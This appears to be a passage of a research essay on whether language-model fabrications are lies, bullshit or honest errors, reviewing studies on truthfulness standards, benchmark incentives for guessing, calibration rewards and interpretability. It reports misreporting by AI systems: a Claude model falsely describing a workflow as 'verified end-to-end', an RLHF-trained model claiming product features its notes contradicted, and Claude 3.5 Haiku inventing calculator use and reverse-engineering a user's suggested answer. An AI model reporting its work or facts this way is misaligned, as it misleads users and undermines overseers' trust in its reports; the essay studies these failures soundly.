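Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucinate" and "confabulate" fail even as metaphors for what language models do. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor uses what we know about one subject to help us understand another. For instance, thinking of the mind as a machine lets us say that we feel a bit rusty.

Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

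- The two subjects may be too different. Calling snakes big worms leaves out that some snakes can kill you.
- There may be no known way to match the parts of one subject to the parts of the other, as with "mathematics is poetry".
- The subject that is supposed to do the explaining may itself be unclear, as in "life is hell".

They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. They reject "confabulation" because researchers use it for too many different things, from symptoms of dementia to healthy people's explanations of their own choices. They also say that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do this. They reject "bullshit" because they think a chatbot has no agenda, and that describing it as if it had intentions doesn't give it any.

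The last objection works better against hard bullshit than soft, which doesn't require the speaker to have an agenda.

The argument from differences between people and chatbots may also rule out harmless metaphors. Minds are very different from machines, but calling a friend who is out of practice "rusty" misleads nobody. A difference makes a metaphor misleading when it leads people to expect the wrong things. "Hallucination" may mislead by suggesting that the model had the facts and misperceived them, and "confabulation" misleads if people conclude that the model must have believed what it said.

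Pantsar and Fabry would prefer plain terms such as "factually incorrect" and "inaccurate". These are safe because they don't imply anything about the model's mind, but they apply equally to the brain myth and the birthday, and not at all to a random date that turns out to be right. "Baseless" would separate the cases better and is just as safe.

### Whether there is anything for a model to get wrong

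*Language Without Propositions* gives a deeper reason to doubt that models make honest errors. It argues that models represent the meanings of pieces of text but do not internally represent propositions (the claims that sentences express) as true or false. The paper develops a 2025 remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that a language model contains nothing corresponding to a proposition such as that Paris is the capital of France.

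The paper distinguishes this problem from unreliable training text, which explains the brain myth. Even a model trained only on true sentences might blend them into a false one, and according to the paper, this is how most invented facts arise.

If models represent no propositions, they can't believe anything, so even repeating the brain myth isn't an honest error. The paper also distinguishes models from human bullshitters, who understand the difference between truth and falsehood and could tell the truth if they wanted to. A model's indifference to truth would be a feature of its design rather than an attitude.

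This conclusion seems too strong. The Llama models that Williams and Bayne discuss seemed to use an internal representation of truth, which is hard to explain if truth plays no part in how models work. The paper considers the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to look for propositions in a model's middle layers, but objects that he plays down how common hallucination is and that changes made after training would make any such content unstable. Frequent errors, though, might mean only that a model often lacks the relevant information or fails to use it. For example, a model could represent the proposition that Einstein was born on 14 March but no comparable proposition about Kalai's birthday.

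### Negligent falsehoods

Suppose Carla had Kalai's birthday in her address book and didn't bother to look. Her mistake would still be honest, but the reporter could fairly blame her for it. Negligence of this kind lies between lying and innocent error, and we may be able to judge models by a similar standard without first settling what they believe.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Since no system can always be right, they propose penalising only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

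Under this standard, evaluators first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything anyone knows, including facts learned later. They then judge whether that likelihood is unacceptable, given the context and how confident the statement sounded. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still fail if it sounded much surer than that.

The evaluators then consider whether a system with the same information could have seen the problem. They can do this by comparing the statement with what other systems say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have said something more accurate, or "I don't know". Evaluators disregard the system's own capability, because companies could otherwise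 escape blame by using weak systems.

This comparison would work poorly for Kalai's dissertation, since all three models that Kalai and colleagues asked for its title made one up. If nearly every system fabricates, none looks negligent beside the others. Evans and colleagues recognize that systems with similar incentives may make similar false claims. They suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, or train benchmark systems to score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark scored it below some threshold.

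With a threshold of 0.5, the answer "15-06" is negligent whether or not DeepSeek-V3 believed it. Evaluators who know Kalai's birthday would score it 0, and a well-calibrated benchmark with no information about him would score it about 0.003. Claude's report would probably fail too, because a benchmark with access to the session could detect that the workflow had never run. Even if the model that repeated the brain myth was sincere, the claim would fail if good systems of the day identified it as a myth, but it would pass if every system had learned it.

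Evans and colleagues give several reasons for leaving belief out. It is unclear which beliefs a model has, if any, and a developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could build a system whose beliefs were especially hard to identify. A rule against saying what one doesn't believe could also backfire, because if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe it.

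There may also be no single believer to examine. Evans and colleagues compare a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know is false. The same problem arises with the network that switches from Alice to Bob when someone asks about the 2024 Olympics, where Bob honestly says that he doesn't know the results. If he added that nobody had the results, evaluators could call that a negligent falsehood without deciding whose beliefs count as the network's.

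### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a broader category, "careless speech", in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). An answer to a factual question falls into this category if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it has at least one of seven faults. Besides errors and inventions, the faults include leaving out vital context, relying on one school of thought, giving no sources and failing to signal uncertainty.

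They say that an answer should signal uncertainty if, for example, the model had few relevant sources or its answers vary substantially over time. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are a clear case. Unlike under the negligence standard, a lucky guess also fails under this one. If "15-06" had been right, evaluators who knew the birthday would have had no falsehood to penalise, but the answer would still have been careless because it didn't signal how little evidence the model had.

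The category may be too broad, however. Read literally, it includes a correct answer about Einstein's birthday that cites no source. A label that covers both the correct "14-03" and the incorrect "15-06" doesn't help a user decide which to trust. A broad category does make sense for Wachter and colleagues' purpose, since they are most concerned about subtle errors that only an expert would notice, and about the gradual effect of those errors on science and education.

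Wachter and colleagues distinguish careless speech from bullshit partly because developers do try to make models truthful. They think Frankfurt's account would suit a model without fine-tuning or other constraints. A company that trains its model for accuracy but releases it with known faults looks more careless than indifferent to truth.

### Whose negligence it is

Negligence normally means failing to take the care one owes somebody, and it is doubtful that a model owes anybody anything. *Chatbot apologies* gives reasons to think that chatbots aren't the kind of moral agents that can apologise. If they aren't, it seems odd to blame one for being careless.

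Both proposals largely avoid this objection. Wachter and colleagues say that care is a human concept and that careless speech results from decisions by the companies that provide models. Evans and colleagues call a statement "negligent" if AI systems could have recognised it as unreliable, but the penalty falls on people. The developer is responsible if the system wasn't built to be reliably truthful. A business might be responsible instead if it told its chatbot always to name a date. Nobody is at fault if the system relied on a misleading source that it had good reason to trust.

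Löhr argues that assertions create commitments to the listener, and that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy can't account for these commitments. But a developer can be negligent without having asserted anything. A dairy that doesn't clean its tanks is to blame for the bad milk, even though nobody there chose to spoil a particular bottle. Löhr's argument still leaves unresolved who must stand by "15-06" or withdraw it when the user objects.

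Wachter and colleagues found few explicit duties to tell the truth in European Union law, and most apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They want providers to have a new legal duty. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability over making models more truthful. The release describes measures such as fact checking and confidence scores. A confidence score might have warned a user about Kalai's birthday, while Claude's report needed to be checked against the session record.

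### What is lost by ignoring belief

Even if the developer is to blame for Claude's report, an engineer needs to know what caused it to prevent another. Claude may have failed to consult the record, misread it, or known what it contained and written something else. Evans and colleagues would count the report as a negligent falsehood in all three cases, because they deliberately disregard why a system said what it did. But only the third case would suggest that Claude might conceal other things it knows.

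The standard can also miss dishonesty. Pablo Ibbieta meant to send the guards to the wrong place but accidentally sent them to the right one, so he said nothing false. The standard would also miss a model that believed its work was faulty but reported it as sound, if the work happened to be sound.

Judging statements by their truth also requires evaluators who can find out the truth. Evans and colleagues expected AI systems to understand some subjects better than the people checking them. The evaluators would then have to either penalise claims they couldn't verify, which would waste the system's knowledge, or accept them, which would let it lie freely. They suggest using training methods that rely less on human judgement and having trusted AI systems check untrusted ones. They also think evaluators should supplement tests of truthfulness with tests of honesty, if they can find a way to measure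 honesty.

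## Guesses that training rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of a model's training contribute to fabrication. Learning to predict text leaves a model prone to errors about arbitrary facts, and the tests that developers then use favour guessing over admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds an experiment on newer models. If the argument is right, "15-06" was the kind of guess that training encourages. Whether it was a lie, bullshit or an honest error depends on the separate question of whether the model knew it was guessing.

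### Why predicting text produces errors

Bad training text explains the brain myth, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if everything it learned from were true. They compare writing answers with an easier task, sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a pile in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile if we accept the answers to which it gives more than a certain probability and reject the rest. They set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors, and prove that

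error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and how often those answers really occur.

For a birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that has no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and sorts half the pile wrongly. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, when the model writes a date, which matches the error rate of picking dates at random.

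A model could avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict the training text poorly, since that text contains birthdays. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. So a model makes these errors because it has learned to predict text well. Kalai and colleagues stress that this applies only to models that have only been pretrained. A system that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never fabricate.

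They also estimate how common such errors should be. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many facts the model never saw, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It doesn't imply that the model forgets what it saw only once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, about a fifth of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, and the model can only guess at those. The figure is approximate because the full theorem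 subtracts some small terms. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 18%.

The theorem explains invented reading lists less well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people mention publications repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few should appear only once. They suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. If so, a model that invents an article on some subject may have been trained on text that mentions real ones, whereas Kalai's birthday may never have appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training data.

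### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. However unsure the model is, some answer has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, taken from two leaderboards and two standalone tests. They cover science questions, mathematics, reasoning, following instructions and fixing software. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may score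 higher than an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

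Benchmarks don't train models, so their scores can only affect what models do indirectly. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on these scores. This is plausible, but the survey of benchmarks doesn't show what any company rewards in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct route. The standard way of training models to reason uses the same scoring as the reward, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.

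### Penalties and confidence targets

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

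Suppose the model's answer has a probability q of being right. Its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. The table gives the expected scores for a blind guess at a birthday and for answers that are 60% and 95% likely to be right.

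| Target t | Penalty for an error | Confidence 1/365 | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. The 2026 version has the correct figure. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the model's expected score whenever it was more than two thirds sure.

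A very small penalty would discourage blind guesses. If a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point, abstaining is better than picking a birthday at random. Deciding what a model should do when it is 60% sure is harder, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. They want the instructions to state the penalty so that one model can adjust to different stakes.

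They tried this on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce fabrication, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Without stated penalties, this reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%, for example, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated the scoring, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

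Stating the penalty didn't stop the models from guessing too often, though. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Either their estimates of how likely they were to be right were poor, or their decisions to answer didn't reflect those estimates.

### Exam answers and answers to users

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students and suggest that models are always taking a test. The comparison also helps clarify what kind of speech act a rewarded guess is. A student who ticks a box at random deceives nobody, because the examiner knows the right answer and knows that the rules reward guessing. The student is betting on the answer rather than vouching for it, so it would be odd to call her a liar because she thinks the answer is probably wrong.

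Unlike an examiner, a user asks for Kalai's birthday because he doesn't know it, and he probably has no idea how developers scored the model's answers in training. So he will naturally take "15-06" as an assertion. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't put him in the examiner's position, because he still can't tell which answers are guesses.

Whether the model's answer is an assertion or a bet may depend on whether the hearer's or the speaker's understanding of the exchange counts. If the hearer's counts, the model has asserted a date, and the definitions of lying differ on whether an assertion made with so little confidence is a lie. If the speaker's counts, a model that treated every question as an exam question would only be betting, like a quiz contestant who doesn't realise the show is over and guesses when someone asks for directions. The developers would have less of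 an excuse, since they know how they scored the answers and how people use them.

Some models can apparently distinguish the two situations. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions with no mention of scoring, it declined to answer 63.2% of them. When they told it that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

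The birthday prompt included the words "if you know", so a person who understood it and guessed anyway couldn't plausibly claim to have thought it was an exam.

### "Shameless guesses"

Scott Alexander develops the comparison with students in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. At school, he guessed on multiple-choice questions when he didn't know the answer. He never guessed on short-answer questions, though "Thomas Edison" might be right for a tenth of questions about who invented something, and "John Smith" has some tiny chance of being right for any question about a name. He also imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay about it anyway, citing an invented historian. He remembers only one classmate who did something like this, in a presentation, and it was very embarrassing.

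Alexander thinks that shame keeps most people from making such guesses, and that models have no shame. Over a vast amount of training, even absurd guesses are sometimes rewarded, so the model learns always to guess. He therefore thinks we should ask why models ever admit ignorance, and he answers that companies reduce the guessing in post-training to a level they find acceptable.

He first called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", and he still likes that description because he thinks "the AI knows what it's doing". His friends talked him out of the title by persuading him that a model that answers "John Smith" is giving its best guess rather than hiding a better answer, even though it knows the guess is very unlikely to be right.

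This is a good reason to distinguish the model from Anna, who knew that her date was wrong, but a weaker reason to think that the model is being honest. "John Smith" may be the model's best guess at the name, but "I don't know" would be a better reply to someone who wants the name. The student who invented a historian has no better essay to offer either, and we would still call him dishonest.

Alexander also says that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. This is true of tests that count only right answers, but not of pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that came next. If nothing in the text indicates a person's birthday, the model does best by giving every date the same probability, and does very badly if it puts nearly all the probability on one wrong date. Pretraining therefore rewards an accurate spread of probabilities. The confident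 "15-06" appears only when the model has to give one date without its probability.

### Whether the model knows it is guessing

Alexander's essay claims that training selected models for guessing and that a model knows, on a particular occasion, that it is guessing. People often conflate these claims, but the arguments about scoring support only the first.

Training changes a model's internal numbers in whatever way raises its score. If scoring never penalised errors, a model that answered every date question with a date would do well without needing any sense of how unsure it was. Kalai and colleagues mention the "test-taker's beliefs" in their proof only to show that guessing is the best policy whatever those beliefs are.

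Scoring of this kind gives a model little reason to track how likely its answers are to be right. It has to work out which answer is most likely, but it should give that answer whether the chance of being right is 90% or 0.3%. With a confidence target, the model also has to work out whether that chance is high enough to answer.

Alexander gives separate evidence that models know they are guessing. He says researchers who look inside a hallucinating model find that features related to deception are active. But he doesn't name a study, and a feature that is active during deception might also be active during fiction or ordinary doubt.

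There is also some evidence that models often don't recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. Some had no definite answer, and others had one but were hard to answer without looking things up or reasoning at length. A model could answer, say that the question was flawed, or say that the question was beyond its abilities. Ren and colleagues scored the models out of 100 for recognising each kind of problem. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising flawed questions but only 29.0 for recognising its own limits. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 69.8 and 4.0.

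Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably help. On mathematical problems, a large Qwen model scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits, while the version that reasons at length scored 0.0, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models come to assume a solution must exist, and attribute the failure to the question when they can't find one.

These scores are consistent with models giving many wrong answers without detecting that they are guessing. But the scores measure only the models' outputs, so a model that could detect when it was guessing, but had learned never to indicate it, would score just as badly.

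In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite research that may help to separate these possibilities. Developers trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken safety rules. The models learned to confess to these violations but not to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors that it doesn't represent internally. If so, many fabrications are not knowing guesses. The birthday might still be one, because a model with no information about a date may be in a very different state from one that has confused two similar facts.

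Claude's claim that the workflow was "verified end-to-end" doesn't fit the exam comparison well, because Claude had the session record and didn't need to guess. Training might also have rewarded reports of success, particularly if graders couldn't easily check them.

### Rewards that penalise overconfidence

If rewards cause models to guess with confidence, different rewards should make them less confident when they guess. Damani and colleagues tested this by having a model give an answer and a number, c, for its confidence. The model earned one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus a penalty based on the Brier score. The penalty was (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one.

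If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by reporting a confidence of c = p, which earns it p² points on average. A model that guesses a birthday and claims to be certain can expect to lose about 0.99 points, while one that reports a confidence of 1/365 can expect to gain a tiny fraction of a point. The reward therefore discourages presenting a guess as knowledge, but not guessing itself. Because p² increases with p, the model also has a reason to give the most likely answer.

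Some other ways of scoring confidence could teach a model to say things it was sure were false. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, can reward wrong answers when it is combined with a point for being right. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 points on average, while an answer the model knew was wrong and reported with zero confidence would earn 0.

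In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. After ordinary training for correctness, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

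These results support the view that ordinary rewards make overconfidence worse. They also show that a model can learn to report its confidence much better without losing much accuracy. But they don't show that the model knew how unsure it was before the new training, which may have taught it to work that out. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that answer from retrieved documents. Many wrong answers came with confidence above 0.8, and a reward for correctness alone treats these the same as hesitant errors.

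Other researchers have trained models to follow the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In an early, failed attempt, the model abstained about equally often whatever target the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause in the training method. The method has the model answer each question several times, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". The wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty.

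He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

The method worked much less well on obscure facts, the closest thing in these tests to Kalai's birthday. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by 0.368 on average, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training. It lost fewer points overall, partly by abstaining more, but was still badly overconfident when it answered. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions tend to come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for the model to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. The training questions may also have been too different from these, since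 they covered mathematics and combining facts from supplied paragraphs.

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues doubt that models can learn to withhold all their wrong answers without also withholding many correct ones. Good calibration isn't enough, because a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. In their simulation, based on how well current methods separate right answers from wrong ones, a model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

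They propose that models should instead express "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence expressed in an answer should match the model's internal confidence, which is how likely it is to give the same answer again. If the model would often give a conflicting answer, its answer should express uncertainty. A model that was 60% confident in each of a hundred answers could then give all of them, suitably hedged, and the user would still get the sixty or so that were right.

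On this view, only a confident error counts as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues call the errors that remain when a model is internally confident "honest mistakes", and think that only more knowledge can fix them. The brain myth would be one of these. DeepSeek-V3's dates clearly fail the test, because the model gave a different date each time but expressed no doubt. To be faithful, it would have had to say that it was guessing or didn't know.

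One objection is that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge selectively, for example by flagging a single date or line of code. Another is that better methods might find a reliable internal signal of truth that would let models avoid their errors. Yona and colleagues support looking for such a signal but doubt that one exists for every obscure fact. Faithful uncertainty is less demanding, because the model only has to report its own state accurately.

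They also describe how training for it could go wrong. If developers teach a model to answer a fixed list of questions with "I don't know", it may learn to say so about things it knows, because what it knows changes during training. It might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person, without drawing on its own uncertainty. Its answers would then sound honest, but we could infer little from them about its internal state.

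Defining confidence by consistency creates a further problem. Yona and colleagues note that post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Suppose it made DeepSeek-V3 answer "15-06" every time, without giving it any new information about Kalai. The model would then count as internally confident and its unhedged answer as faithful, so training would have turned a guess into an "honest mistake".

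## What models represent when they fabricate

Training that rewards guessing can produce the same confident answer whether or not the model represents its answer as a guess. To tell these cases apart, researchers have looked for other evidence of what the model represents, by asking the same question in different forms and comparing the replies, and by examining the model's internal activity as it writes.

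### The Bullshit Index

If bullshitters are indifferent to the truth, as Frankfurt held, then what they say shouldn't depend on what they believe. Liang and colleagues, in *Machine Bullshit*, turn this idea into a measurement. For each of many statements, they estimate the model's belief, which is the probability it gives to the statement being true. They also record whether the model tells the user that the statement is true. Their index is

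Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. Because each claim is just a yes or a no, the correlation works out as

r = (Y − N) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here Y is the average belief in the statements the model calls true, N is the average belief in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true.

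Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so σ is about 0.354. The table shows four ways it might answer.

| Claims | Y | N | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| no, no, yes, yes | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Suppose a model believes the answers to four questions are yes, yes, no and no. If it gives those answers, it scores close to 0. If it answers yes, no, no, yes, it scores 1 because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. If it asserts the opposite of everything it believes, it also scores close to 0, because a liar's claims depend on beliefs as closely as a sincere speaker's do. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two by the sign of r, the correlation between claims and beliefs, and interpret a value near −1 as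 systematic lying.

A model that believes the brain myth and repeats it is sincere by this measure. But a model with no information about Kalai's birthday gives every date the same probability, so σ is zero and r is undefined. The index describes a tendency across many statements that the model believes to varying degrees, so we can't use it to classify a single answer.

### The shopping experiment

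Liang and colleagues used simulated shopping conversations to test whether RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth. A shopper who can see only the prices of three products asks a chatbot which of them has some feature, such as an OLED screen. The chatbot has notes on the products, and the researchers varied the information in them about the cheapest one. Another language model judged what the chatbot had claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

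| Notes on the feature | Claimed it before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. An older Llama model changed in a similar way.

When the notes didn't specify the feature, any claim that it was present was a fabrication. The model expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of these cases before the training and in only 9.7% afterwards. When the notes listed the feature as absent, the same claim contradicted information the model had just received. The training therefore increased both baseless claims and claims that look more like lies.

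The training might instead have confused the model about the products. To check, the researchers asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token of its reply as a measure of its belief. They conclude that the model mostly kept track of the truth but became "uncommitted to reporting it", which would mean the false claims weren't honest errors.

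The first word of a reply is only a rough guide to what a model believes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, began with "No" after confirming that 3 + 5 = 8. Answering a multiple-choice question is also a different task from talking to a shopper, and the model may not use the same information in both.

A high index doesn't necessarily mean indifference, either. The model in the first table that answers yes, yes, yes, no might be following a strict rule of saying yes unless it thinks a statement is at most 10% likely. Its claims would then depend entirely on its beliefs, but it still scores 0.35. The trained Llama model may likewise have developed a strong bias towards yes. It still claimed the feature more often when the notes listed it as present than when they listed it as absent, whereas a completely indifferent model would have claimed it equally often in both cases. Such a bias makes a model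 unreliable, but it isn't quite the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described.

Liang and colleagues also tested two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.987 and 0.952. These scores are hard to interpret. The notes in every scenario they used contained bad news about the product, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little to correlate with anything. The scores also don't match the correlations printed beside them. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52.

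### Familiar names

Research on a model's internal workings gives a more detailed picture of one kind of fabrication. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a sport. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features influence which others, then tested these by strengthening or suppressing the features in the original model.

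Researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definite record of him. When they removed the chat format and had Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let Haiku answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, which on some attempts was chess.

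This mechanism can go wrong without anyone interfering. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it declined to answer. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline the question about Karpathy too.

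Haiku seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. If we call this state a belief, it was a false belief about Haiku's own knowledge. People make a similar mistake when they are sure they know a singer's first album, start to name it and then say whichever title comes to mind.

This affects whether DeepSeek-V3 lied when it implied that it knew Kalai's birthday. Kalai is a published computer scientist, so his name may have been familiar enough to affect DeepSeek-V3 as Karpathy's affected Haiku. If so, the claim to know was an honest error, even though the date was a guess. But DeepSeek-V3 is a different model, and this is only one possible explanation of its answers.

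The explanation of Haiku's behaviour is also incomplete. To get interesting effects, Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far more than they normally vary. They expected that strengthening the "unknown name" features would make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, but it didn't. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they present are successes.

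### Invented calculations

The same researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Haiku gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and describe this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. They caution that their method could have missed something. Haiku might, for example, have been biased towards numbers near 1 or −1, where the cosines of random angles tend to fall.

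In another version, the user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features involved in this backward step moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Haiku changed its working to arrive at the new number. They also varied the suggested answer to an easier problem that required the square root of 64, and Haiku always worked out the root correctly.

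The cosine Haiku reported depended on what the user expected to hear, and apparently not at all on the real cosine. This fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit better than it fits lying, since Haiku apparently had no value for the cosine to hide.

Haiku also claimed to have used a calculator. The experiment suggests that Haiku didn't calculate the number, but doesn't show whether anything in Haiku represented that it had no calculator. Haiku may simply have been writing the way people do when they solve such problems.

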